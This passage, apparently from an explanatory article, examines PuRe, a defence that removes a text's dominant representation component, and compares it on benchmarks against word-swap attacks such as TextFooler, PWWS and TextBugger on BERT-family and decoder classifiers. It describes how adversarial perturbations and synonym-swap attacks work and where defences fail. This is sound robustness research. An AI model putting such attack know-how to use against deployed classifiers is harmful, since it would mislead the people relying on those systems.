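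In the middle row, removal achieves nothing. An attacker can exploit a useless direction only if the classifier puts weight on it, and classifiers usually put weight on useful directions. Each of the first two premises therefore makes the other less likely, although they can both be true. For example, if the first coordinate is 10 in every training text, only the sum $10w_1 + b$ affects the loss, so training need not bring $w_1$ to zero. An attacker who finds a word that lowers the coordinate can then exploit the leftover weight. It is unclear how often this happens in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most influenced predictions, which is closer to the middle row.

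In the bottom row, the first coordinate contributes half of the score but very little of the weight vector's length, so removing it halves the distance.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, proved the corresponding result for a linear classifier that receives a projected image. To alter the label, a change to the image must be at least as long as the score divided by the length of the projected weight vector. They add the same caution that a shorter weight vector raises this minimum if the score is unchanged, but shortening the vector may also lower the score.

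Removal also changes how large an attack is relative to the vector it alters. Removing the first component of the representation (10, 1) erases a change of (2, 0) but keeps a change of (0, 0.5). The vector's length falls from 10.05 to 1, so the change that remains grows from 5% of the length to 50%. This ratio makes no difference to a linear classifier with fixed weights, but it matters if a later step rescales vectors to a standard length or if fine-tuning enlarges the weights to make up for the smaller inputs.

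### When an attack moves the removed direction

An attacker can't change $v$ under corpus-level removal, but under PuRe, altering a token shifts $v$ by an amount that depends on the direction in which the token's representation moves.

In the earlier example, the text has token vectors (4, 1), (4, −1) and (5, 1), and its dominant direction $v_1$ lies about 5 degrees from the first axis. If an attack moves the last token to (7, 1), roughly along $v_1$, the direction turns by less than 0.2 degrees. The defence works as intended here, because the attack moves the token by 2 but changes its vector after removal by only 0.16.

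Now suppose the attack moves the same token by the same distance sideways, to (5, −1). The removed direction turns by 10.5 degrees. This changes the first token after removal from (−0.058, 0.627) to (0.124, 1.356), even though the attacker did not touch that token. The average of the three tokens after removal goes from (0.006, −0.064) to (0.006, 0.064), a change twice as long as the average vector itself.

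To a first approximation, moving a token sideways by $\delta$ turns the dominant direction by an angle (in radians) of

$$\theta \approx \frac{a\,\delta}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

where $a$ is the token's extent along $v_1$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two largest squared singular values. If all $n$ tokens extend about equally far along $v_1$ and little else is large, the angle is roughly $\delta/(na)$. The shift is therefore small when the text is long, when its tokens align strongly, and when the attack mostly moves tokens along $v_1$ anyway.

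The shift can be drastic when the top two directions are almost equally strong. A text with token vectors (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) has squared singular values of 18 and 16, so removal deletes the first axis and leaves only (0, 4). If an attack lengthens the last vector to (0, 5), the second value rises from 16 to 25. Removal then deletes the second axis and leaves the two copies of (3, 0), which are orthogonal to what was left of the original text.

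Training with PuRe may bring models closer to such ties. A second direction can be as strong as the top one only if the top one's share of the squared length is at most 50%, and training with PuRe lowers the estimated minimum for that share from 63% to 35%.

### Directions that fool a network on many inputs

Most of the evidence that attackers can exploit directions shared by many inputs comes from image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that changes a network's label for most images it is added to. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then cuts the pattern back to the permitted size. They built the patterns from 10,000 images and let no pixel change by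 more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. On 50,000 other images, the patterns changed 78% to 94% of the labels across the six networks tested.

To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the shortest route to the decision boundary from each of many images. These routes meet the boundary at right angles, so they show which way it faces. The singular values of the matrix of routes fell off much faster than they would for random directions, which means that the boundary faces similar ways around very different images. They then tested perturbations of a fixed norm, about 4% of an average image's, on the network CaffeNet. A random perturbation changed about 10% of the labels. One drawn at random from the span of the 100 strongest singular directions changed nearly 38%, and the pattern found by their algorithm changed 85%.

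Two results from this study count against deleting a single dominant component. First, five patterns that the algorithm found for the same network had cosines of at most 0.1 with each other, so many nearly orthogonal directions fool a network, and removing one would leave the others. Second, the average image, used as a perturbation, changed far fewer labels than the algorithm's pattern at comparable lengths. Pixel values are never negative, so the average image should lie close to the dominant uncentred direction of the image set, which therefore seems to be a poor choice for an attacker, at least in pixel space.

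Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, connected shared perturbations to singular vectors of the Jacobian, rather than of the matrix of representations. The Jacobian records how much each value in a hidden layer changes when each input value changes. They stacked the Jacobians of 64 images and repeatedly multiplied a trial pattern by the stack and its transpose, with rescaling, until it approached the pattern that changes the hidden layer most over all 64 images. The best patterns changed the labels of 44% to 60% of 50,000 images, depending on the network. On one of the networks, a pattern computed from only 16 images still changed 56% of the labels. A larger singular value did not reliably mean a better attack. In one network, a layer with a singular value of 785 gave the pattern that changed 60% of the labels, while a layer with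 a value of 3,064 gave one that changed 52%.

A network's representations can vary most in one direction (the dominant principal component) while the network is most sensitive to changes in another (the top singular vector of the Jacobian). The two directions coincide in a simple case, which is probably the best geometric argument for PuRe. Suppose that a layer computes $h = Jx$ and that its inputs have variance 1 in every direction. The covariance of $h$ is then $JJ^\top$, and its dominant component is the direction in which $h$ moves under the most amplified input change. If $J$ multiplies the first coordinate by 5 and leaves the second alone, the hidden variances are 25 and 1. An input change of length 1 can then move $h$ by up to 5, and removing the dominant component reduces that maximum to 1.

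However, the layer also amplifies useful information along the first coordinate by the same factor of 5, so removing that coordinate deletes this information along with the attack. Real inputs are also spread unevenly. A component can be dominant because texts vary a lot along it or because their average value along it is large, even if the network is no more sensitive to it than to other components.

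Work on handwritten digits gives some indirect support to the idea that concentration is a weakness. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) collected a separate perturbation for each test image and found that most of them lay in the span of a few singular directions. The perturbations were less concentrated for a model trained on attacked images. This result compares only perturbations, though, and the representations might have been just as uneven in both models. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), later theory traces shared perturbations to directions along which the decision boundary curves sharply near many inputs at once, an effect that the linear example cannot represent because its boundary is flat.

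### Low-variance directions

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that strong attacks exploit directions in which the data hardly vary, which is almost the opposite of PuRe's premises. Training examples constrain a boundary only where they lie. If the data hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt until it runs almost parallel to the data. Nearly all the examples stay on the correct side, but the boundary now passes very close to them.

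For normally distributed data with variance $v_z$ along the flat direction and $v_\perp$ across it, tilting the boundary from angle $\theta_1$ to angle $\theta_2$ relabels the following share of the points:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

When the variances along the two axes are 1 and one millionth, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the points, so accuracy on ordinary data barely changes. But for a point one unit from the centre along the high-variance axis, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16, so an attacker needs a perturbation only about one-sixth as large to change its label.

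Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on images of handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard dataset of small digit images. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to leave a wide gap between the classes, with seven strengths of regularisation, which here is a penalty on large weights. The angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 was about 4 degrees under the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees under the weakest. With weak penalties, the classifier fitted the training images almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and its weight shifted to directions along which the images varied little. It did best on new images with an intermediate penalty, where it used each direction roughly in proportion to how much the images varied along it.

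They also trained the classifier on whitened images. It misclassified only 1.5% of test images, but changing an image by a distance of around $10^{-18}$ was enough to flip its predicted label. Rounding errors had left a little variance in some directions that should have had none, and whitening had magnified it enormously. Tanay and Griffin note that a minimum-variance threshold would have prevented such an extreme result, but the experiment is still a clear counterexample to any general claim that isotropy makes a classifier robust.

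They only hypothesised that the explanation extends to deep networks, on the grounds that the perturbations that fool such networks look noisy, like those that fooled their overfitted linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) built on this, conjecturing that training on attacked images works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

If boundary tilting is the main cause of fragility, removing the dominant components leaves in place the weak ones that attacks exploit. It could even increase fragility, because the classifier would have to rely more on those weak components.

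### Defences that keep the strongest components

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, turned the low-variance theory into a defence that keeps the input's highest-variance components and deletes its lowest-variance ones. For two components to influence a linear classifier's score equally, their weights must be inversely proportional to their standard deviations, so a component with a standard deviation of 1 needs ten times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 10. The most efficient attack on a linear classifier moves the input along the weight vector, so it mostly changes low-variance components with large weights. Deleting these components removes a little of the information the classifier uses but much more of the attacker's influence on the score.

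They also proposed a softer version called anti-whitening. It multiplies each component by a power of its standard deviation, which exaggerates the unevenness that whitening would remove. The classifier can still use weak components, but only by giving them even larger weights, which regularisation discourages.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST digits and on smartphone recordings of activities such as walking and sitting. Their attackers included one who knew every detail of the defended model. With the defence, attackers had to change an input by up to five times as much to fool the model. At a fixed size of change, attacks succeeded between 2 and 50 times less often. Accuracy on unmodified inputs mostly fell by 0.5% to 2%.

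Their digit classifier is also a counterexample to the premise that dominant components are uninformative. Weights generally fell as variance rose, but the first component had both the largest variance and the largest weight. It was nearly parallel to the difference between the class averages and was by far the most useful component for classification. Removing it from these data would probably reduce accuracy greatly.

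Something similar could happen in a fine-tuned text classifier, since training pushes the classes apart in the final layer and may make the difference between them a dominant component of the whole dataset. Instance-level removal computes its direction from the tokens of one text, so it would not necessarily delete that component. But when the mean is large, that direction should often be close to the text's average vector, and removing it would then also remove any information about the label that the average contains.

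Keeping only the strongest components worked poorly as a defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) attacked 26 models that used it. The defence made a small fully connected network harder to fool, but still less secure than an undefended convolutional network, and adding it to a convolutional network did not help. The gain Bhagoji and colleagues measured may therefore have depended on their simple models, so it is weak evidence that low-variance directions explain why better models are fragile.

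Steunou and colleagues revived the approach with sparse components, each drawing on only about 5% of the pixels. Their classifiers used 100 to 200 components of MNIST images. One of the attacks they tested was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary components, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse ones. With a shift of 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary components and about 70% with sparse ones.

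Keeping more components, including weaker ones, raised clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness, as the low-variance theory predicts. But most of the robustness gain in this study came from which pixels each component uses, not from how much variance it has. The gain was also largest against attacks limited in how much they could change each pixel, and smaller against attacks limited in the overall length of the change, so a representation's robustness can depend on how the size of the change is measured.

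### How fast the variances should fall

Another line of theory considers the whole spectrum, the list of variances from the strongest component to the weakest. It began with a 2019 study by Stringer and colleagues, summarised in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020). They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at large sets of pictures, including 2,800 photographs. The variance of the $n$th principal component was roughly proportional to $1/n$.

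They also proved a limit on how slowly the variances can fall. Suppose that the inputs lie on a surface of $d$ dimensions and that the number of neurons grows without bound. For the code to be continuous and differentiable, its variances must fall faster than

$$n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{2}{d}$$

If they fall more slowly, too much of the code represents fine detail, and a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the response. For inputs with many dimensions, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the mouse code appears to use about as many dimensions as it can while remaining smooth.

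By the measures used for language models, such a code is very uneven. A 768-dimensional space with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has an IsoScore of 0.04, calculated from the measure's formula, and its first component holds 14% of the variance. Deleting that component raises the IsoScore to 0.08 but doesn't change how fast the remaining variances fall, which is all the theorem depends on. Whitening makes all the variances equal. The theory is therefore an argument against whitening, but it gives no reason to expect benefit or harm from removing one dominant component.

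Nassar and colleagues tested whether a 1/n spectrum makes artificial networks more robust. They trained small networks on MNIST with a penalty that pulled the variances of the tenth and later components towards a 1/n curve. They attacked the networks with FGSM and with a stronger method that takes 40 small steps, and repeated each experiment from three random starting points. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty substantially improved accuracy under both attacks, although training included no attacked images. The penalised network also spread its variance over many more dimensions than the ordinary one. These results give some support to the idea that a more even representation is more robust, at least up to a point.

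Results for deeper networks were mixed. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, whitening the second layer reduced robustness, and a 1/n penalty on the last layer did not restore it. Without whitening, penalising every layer made this network more robust, but penalising only the last layer did not. For a convolutional network, penalising the last layer was enough to improve robustness. A different penalty, which directly reduced the loss's sensitivity to the input, made networks more robust to attack than the 1/n penalty did, even though their spectra did not follow 1/n. Nassar and colleagues conclude that a network can be robust without a 1/n spectrum. Because the 1/n penalty did not constrain the first nine components, the experiments do not test the effect of deleting any of them as a defence.

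In *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020) trained networks with 200 units per layer on MNIST, using a separate error signal for each layer. They estimated how steeply variance fell across the first ten principal components, which held more than 95% of the total. Deeper layers had steeper spectra and withstood perturbations better. Under random noise, accuracy and steepness rose and fell together. Under FGSM, accuracy kept falling as the attack grew stronger, while the spectrum first became steeper and then flatter. The spectrum therefore predicts resistance to random noise better than resistance to adversarial attacks.

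In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained each layer to keep inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. They used networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, tested them on MNIST digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, and averaged the results over ten runs. These networks were more accurate under FGSM attacks and random noise than conventionally trained ones. The variances of the principal components followed one power law for the strong components and another for the weak ones, as a 2025 reanalysis of the mouse visual cortex had also found. The variances of the weak components fell more slowly in the conventional networks, and Ren and colleagues propose this as the reason those networks are fragile.

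In Ren and colleagues' networks, the representation also became less isotropic from layer to layer while robustness increased, which is the reverse of what PuRe's premises would suggest. But the training method changes both the distances between classes and the spectrum, and wider gaps between classes alone could explain the robustness.

### What each theory assumes about the attacker

The theories disagree partly because they describe different attackers:

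| Theory | What the attacker can do | Where the model is weakest | Expected effect of removing the top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuRe's premises | Swap a few words | Along dominant components | More robust |
| Shared perturbations | Add the same small pattern to any image | Where the network is most sensitive | Helpful only if sensitivity and dominance coincide |
| Boundary tilting | Move an input a short way in any direction | Along low-variance directions | None, or less robust |
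| Spectral smoothness | Make any tiny change to the input | In the fine detail held by weak components | Little |

Someone who attacks a text classifier by swapping words cannot move a representation a short way in any direction. Each permitted swap moves it by some fixed amount $\delta$, and there may be only a few dozen of them. If the text's score after removal is positive and the removed direction stays put, a swap changes the label when

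$$w \cdot P\delta < -(w \cdot Ph + b)$$

A low-variance direction is dangerous only if some synonym swap moves the text along it. Attackers have a limited choice of swaps, so the boundary-tilting theory probably overstates the danger for text. This limit is also the best reason to take PuRe's second premise seriously. If most available swaps shift a text mainly along its dominant component, removing that component will block them, even though other weaknesses remain.

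Evidence from images supports the premise that many inputs share directions an attacker can exploit, but those directions need not be dominant components. Dominant components are plausibly uninformative when they encode word frequency, but the first component of handwritten digits is informative. Removing a component moves inputs farther from the decision boundary only when it reduces the classifier's score by a smaller proportion than it reduces the norm of the weight vector. Measuring how much of $w \cdot \delta$ lies along the removed direction in successful attacks would show whether a given text classifier meets these conditions.

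## Tests on text classifiers under attack

A BERT classifier trained with PuRe keeps much more of its accuracy under attack than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. On SST2, PuRe raised BERT-base's accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that swaps words, from 6.32% to 30.37%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.09% to 90.88%. Some other models gained much less, and a defence that needs little compute, not tested in the PuRe experiments, has scored higher.

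### Datasets and attacks

Wang and colleagues tested PuRe on eight English datasets. In four of them, the model labels single sentences as positive or negative (SST2 and MR, from film reviews, and CR, from customer reviews) or as subjective or objective (SUBJ). The task in MRPC is to decide whether two news sentences mean the same thing, and in SICK, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, with three and five possible answers per question. They attacked every test text, whereas many earlier studies used only a sample. For SIQA and CSQA, whose test sets are not public, they used the validation sets.

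All three attacks rank and replace words as described earlier, but choose the replacements differently. TextFooler chooses words whose vectors lie close to the original's. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and prioritises the swaps that change the prediction most. TextBugger can also misspell words or use look-alike characters, such as "th3" for "the". Wang and colleagues ran the attacks with the default settings of TextAttack, an open-source library. On SIQA and CSQA, they used only TextFooler.

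An accuracy of 30% under attack is a large improvement on 6%, but it is still poor, because a program that gave every text the same label would score about 50% on a balanced two-label dataset, with or without an attacker. TextFooler caused the PuRe model to mislabel two-thirds of the SST2 sentences that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

### The rival defences

The comparison covers ordinary fine-tuning and nine defences. Several of these use adversarial training, which exposes the model to harmful changes while it learns. Words can't change by small amounts, so these methods shift the word vectors instead. PGD, the simplest of them, solves

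$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

For each training text $x$ with label $y$, the inner step searches for the shift $\delta$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $L$. The outer step then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the shifted text. The search for $\delta$ takes several passes through the model, which makes training slow.

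The table gives each method's training and running time on MRPC with BERT-base, as a multiple of the time for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

| Defence | What it does | Training | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Trains on word vectors shifted in a harmful direction | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| FreeLB | Like PGD, but learns from every step of the search | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| InfoBERT | Adversarial training that also discards word-level information irrelevant to the label | 3.8 | 1.0 |
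| TAVAT | Like PGD, with an additional shift for each token | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| DNE | Trains on mixtures of a word's vector and its synonyms' vectors | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| SAFER | Swaps in random synonyms and takes the most common prediction | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Flooding-X | Keeps the training loss from settling below a set level | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ALS | Trains towards softened labels instead of full certainty | 1.1 | 1.0 |
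| AdvFooler | Adds random noise to hidden representations when the model is in use | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| PuRe | Removes each text's dominant component | 1.2 | 1.1 |

PuRe takes much less time to train than most adversarial training methods, and it adds little to the running time. The figures for DNE and SAFER leave out the time these methods need to prepare synonym lists.

In the same timing comparison, SAFER is listed as lowering the APDR on MRPC by 16.99 points and DNE by 0.45. The main results imply the reverse, so the two figures were probably swapped. As printed, they make SAFER look almost as effective as PuRe (17.17 points) and slightly faster.

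### Results with BERT-base

PuRe had the lowest APDR on all six datasets that faced the three attacks:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, PuRe | APDR, ordinary | APDR, best rival | APDR, PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 92.09 | 90.88 | 81.73 | 69.83 (ALS) | 58.35 |
| SUBJ | 97.40 | 96.75 | 55.37 | 34.30 (TAVAT) | 23.62 |
| CR | 92.28 | 88.82 | 81.46 | 64.43 (TAVAT) | 51.69 |
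| MR | 85.64 | 85.64 | 83.09 | 72.15 (ALS) | 62.03 |
| MRPC | 84.40 | 82.20 | 96.06 | 79.07 (DNE) | 78.89 |
| SICK | 86.93 | 84.32 | 72.26 | 57.18 (PGD) | 53.85 |

PuRe also had the highest accuracy under attack in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack. In the other three, PGD did slightly better against PWWS on SICK, and DNE did better against TextFooler and PWWS on MRPC.

DNE nearly ties with PuRe on MRPC, but that result overstates its robustness. Its accuracy was 21.97% under TextFooler, against 17.22% for PuRe, but only 4.70% under TextBugger, against 16.29%. This is probably because DNE trains on synonyms, while TextBugger also uses misspellings. DNE's clean accuracy was 73.04%, about nine points below PuRe's, which also makes its drop rate look better.

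PuRe reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The largest loss was 3.46 points on CR, or 13 of the 376 test reviews. Wang and colleagues give one figure per test and don't report variation between training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. For example, PuRe's lead over TAVAT under TextBugger on CR is only three reviews. Most of the gains in accuracy under attack are too large for chance to be a serious concern. The comparison may still favour PuRe slightly, because the other methods ran at their default settings, while PuRe used the settings that Wang and colleagues found best for SST2.

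They suggest that simple sentences, like those in SST2, may be easier to push across a decision boundary, and that more complex relations between sentences, like those in SICK, may spread out the effect of an attack. The other results don't fit this explanation well. MRPC also compares pairs of sentences and was the hardest to defend, while SUBJ consists of single sentences and was the easiest. The datasets rank in nearly the same order with PuRe as with the undefended model, so the differences probably reflect how hard each dataset is to defend in general.

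PuRe made only small gains on the commonsense questions. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 3.68% to 11.62% on SIQA and from 3.28% to 7.61% on CSQA, while clean accuracy fell by 1.9 and 1.2 points. PuRe still did better than ALS and Flooding-X, the only other defences in these two tests. Random guessing would get about 33% on SIQA and 20% on CSQA, so the defended model is still very easy to fool.

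A more direct defence is to add attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. Wang and colleagues tried this on SST2, starting with one attacked version of each sentence and working up to four, which made the training set five times its original size. The APDR fell at first, then levelled off when the set was four to five times as large, but it never got as low as PuRe's 58.35%. PuRe also doesn't require generating attacked texts or training on them.

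### Transfer between datasets

Wang and colleagues also trained models on one dataset and tested them on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, PuRe | APDR, ordinary | APDR, best rival | APDR, PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | SST2 | 84.24 | 77.65 | 85.66 | 72.66 (DNE) | 61.72 |
| SST2 | CR | 85.37 | 82.18 | 84.53 | 72.97 (SAFER) | 71.31 |
| MR | SST2 | 93.68 | 95.72 | 77.08 | 59.41 (SAFER) | 62.74 |
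| SST2 | MR | 88.84 | 88.65 | 82.23 | 64.34 (SAFER) | 69.70 |

PuRe had its largest loss of accuracy on unmodified texts, 6.6 points, when moved from customer reviews to film reviews, and every rival was more accurate on those texts. PuRe still had the highest accuracy under attack, averaged over the three attacks. Someone who expects few attacks but many unfamiliar texts might reasonably prefer an ordinary model here.

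The tests that train on MR and evaluate on SST2, or the reverse, provide little evidence about transfer, because both datasets draw on the same collection of film-review sentences. Some test sentences from one are probably in the other's training set. This would explain why the PuRe model trained on MR scored higher on SST2 (95.72%) than the one trained on SST2 itself (90.88%).

SAFER's lead in these two tests is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the random synonyms SAFER uses, which make the model less sensitive to small changes and harder for an attacker to predict. But SAFER also used random synonyms in the main tests, where its APDR on SST2 was 80.29%, hardly better than with no defence.

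Two details suggest that SAFER may have run differently in the main and transfer tests. In the timing comparison it was as fast as an ordinary model, although it should classify many altered copies of each text. In the main test, PWWS needed about 129 queries per SST2 sentence against SAFER, close to the figure for an ordinary model. In the transfer tests it needed only 105 to 107, close to the figure for DNE. If the main tests left out SAFER's vote over altered copies, they understate how well it defends against attacks.

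### Differences between models

Wang and colleagues repeated the SST2 test on 13 models, including BGE and GIST, which are encoders trained to produce text embeddings, and the decoders OPT and Qwen2.5.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, PuRe | APDR, ordinary | APDR, PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 92.09 | 90.88 | 81.73 | 58.35 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 93.08 | 91.71 | 79.53 | 56.81 |
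| RoBERTa-base | 124 | 94.84 | 92.97 | 81.18 | 70.47 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 95.17 | 94.67 | 74.36 | 68.72 |
| DeBERTa-base | 184 | 95.50 | 94.18 | 72.59 | 63.64 |
| DeBERTa-large | 435 | 96.54 | 94.95 | 72.28 | 46.54 |
| BGE-base | 109 | 93.03 | 89.35 | 81.54 | 64.94 |
| BGE-large | 335 | 94.07 | 91.93 | 77.48 | 57.09 |
| GIST-base | 109 | 92.86 | 89.02 | 82.40 | 64.10 |
| GIST-large | 335 | 94.45 | 92.09 | 78.83 | 61.32 |
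| OPT-base | 125 | 92.48 | 86.44 | 83.53 | 72.93 |
| OPT-large | 331 | 93.25 | 90.28 | 83.16 | 70.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 | 93.47 | 91.43 | 79.57 | 78.04 |

The APDR fell by 26 points for DeBERTa-large and by about 23 for both sizes of BERT, but by only 6 for RoBERTa-large and 1.5 for Qwen2.5. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 5.66% to 9.06% under TextFooler, didn't change under PWWS, and fell slightly under TextBugger. Its drop rates for the last two attacks still improved a little, but only because its clean accuracy was lower. OPT-base had the largest loss of clean accuracy, at 6 points.

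One of Wang and colleagues' two explanations for the weak result on Qwen2.5 is that larger generative models have more complex representations, so an attack affects several principal components and removing one is not enough. Size can't be the main reason, since Qwen2.5-0.5B has only about 14% more parameters than DeBERTa-large, which gained the most. Being a decoder doesn't explain the result on its own either, because both OPT models are decoders, and they gained about as much as RoBERTa-base and more than RoBERTa-large.

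The second explanation is the way encoders such as BERT are trained. Wang and colleagues argue that learning to fill in masked words makes them rely on nearby words and confines an attack's effect to a few dimensions. But RoBERTa learned in the same way as BERT and gained far less. The explanation also doesn't fit the model with the largest gain, because the DeBERTa models in the test were version 3, which learned mainly by spotting words that another network had replaced.

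### Removing more components from Qwen2.5

If attacks on Qwen2.5 affect several components, removing more of them should help. Wang and colleagues tested this on SST2:

| Components removed | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under PWWS | APDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 93.47 | 5.66 | 34.71 | 16.91 | 79.6 |
| 1 | 91.43 | 9.06 | 34.27 | 16.91 | 78.0 |
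| 3 | 91.16 | 13.18 | 39.81 | 21.86 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 87.64 | 13.73 | 39.32 | 23.56 | 70.9 |

(The last two APDR figures are calculated from the accuracies in the same rows.)

Removing three components instead of one helped against all three attacks and lowered clean accuracy only slightly further. Removing five lowered it by another 3.5 points and brought little further benefit. Three was the best of these settings, but it lowered the APDR by only about 7 points, less than a third of the reduction for BERT-base. This supports the idea that one component is too few for Qwen2.5, but also shows that the number of components explains only a small part of the gap with BERT-base. Wang and colleagues say that removing more than one component from encoders sharply reduced clean accuracy, but they give no figures.

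They connect the result to Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that one coordinate dominates cosine similarity in encoders, while three dominate it in GPT-2. But three dominant coordinates don't necessarily produce three dominant components. If three coordinates are about 10 in every token, all the token vectors share one long vector, (10, 10, 10, 0, …), and removing that single direction removes all three large values. Three components would be needed only if the coordinates varied independently. Timkey and van Schijndel also compared random tokens from a large corpus, whereas PuRe computes the dominant component within one text.

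A better test would decompose Qwen2.5's token vectors for individual texts into principal components, then measure how much of the change caused by a successful attack lies along each one. If most of the change lay outside the first few components, the explanation would hold, and it would also be clear why removing five components helps so little.

### A defence missing from the comparison

Wang and Lin (2025), two members of the PuRe team, had already tested a defence that appears to work better. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* compared eight defences against the TextFooler and TextBugger attacks. The best two, TTSO and Wang and Lin's own variant TTSO++, change only the training loss. TTSO divides the classifier's scores by a "temperature" of 10 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. TTSO++ also adjusts the temperature according to how uncertain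 each prediction is. Training took about 10% longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

The two sets of results are reasonably comparable. Both used TextAttack's default settings and the full test sets, and the MRPC results for ordinary fine-tuning, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT on BERT-base are identical in the two papers. TTSO++ had higher accuracy than PuRe on every shared combination of model and dataset, both with and without an attack:

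| Model and dataset | Clean, PuRe | Clean, TTSO++ | Under TextFooler, PuRe | Under TextFooler, TTSO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST2 | 90.88 | 91.76 | 30.37 | 43.27 |
| BERT-base, MR | 85.64 | 86.02 | 25.89 | 38.09 |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 82.20 | 83.48 | 17.22 | 42.49 |
| RoBERTa-base, SST2 | 92.97 | 94.78 | 16.14 | 48.93 |
| DeBERTa-base, SST2 | 94.18 | 95.55 | 21.31 | 56.07 |

The gap was widest for the models that PuRe helped least. TTSO++ also did better under TextBugger in all five cases. PuRe beat the defences in its own comparison, but its accuracy under these attacks was not the highest reported.

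These scores may overstate how robust TTSO++ is, because the attacks are guided by small changes in the model's confidence. Wang and Lin describe an "illusion of robustness" in which a model is so confident that its probabilities barely respond to a single swap, so the attacker has little to guide its next change. A model trained at a temperature of 10 but used at the normal temperature of 1 would tend to be extremely confident. TTSO was designed to give real robustness, but attacks that don't depend on confidence would be a more convincing test. PuRe needs the same test, especially since its random numbers can make the scores slightly noisy.

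The two papers' commonsense results are not comparable. In Wang and Lin's test, an undefended RoBERTa-base model scored 57.98% on SIQA under TextFooler, while the undefended BERT-base model in the PuRe paper scored 3.68%. The two models are about equally easy to fool on SST2, so the attacks were probably set up differently.

DiffuseDef is another strong rival. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, recommends it as the main baseline for diffusion-based attacks on text and credits it with state-of-the-art accuracy under attack. DiffuseDef adds noise to a text's hidden representation, removes the noise in several steps, and averages several results before classifying the text. Wang and colleagues did not include it in their tests.

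### Limits and follow-up work

The PuRe experiments cover only models with fewer than 500 million parameters and only classification or multiple-choice tasks. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method works for larger models or for text generation. The attacks date from 2018 to 2020, and none was adapted to PuRe. Their age is partly a problem with the field's tools, because TextAttack has few attacks newer than 2021. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting attacked texts, still relied on TextFooler, PWWS and two other attacks from 2020.

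No independent replication of PuRe is known as of December 2026. The only known follow-up, *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shares three of its four authors with PuRe. It applied the same kind of removal to Llama 3 8B, a decoder about 16 times as large as Qwen2.5-0.5B, and fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights.

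| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, with removal | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking facts) | 51.76 | 81.65 | 24.46 | 76.25 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 44.00 | 79.26 | 50.99 | 76.30 |
| CSQA | 68.14 | 78.62 | 48.03 | 70.54 |
| SIQA | 52.60 | 79.99 | 40.60 | 75.51 |

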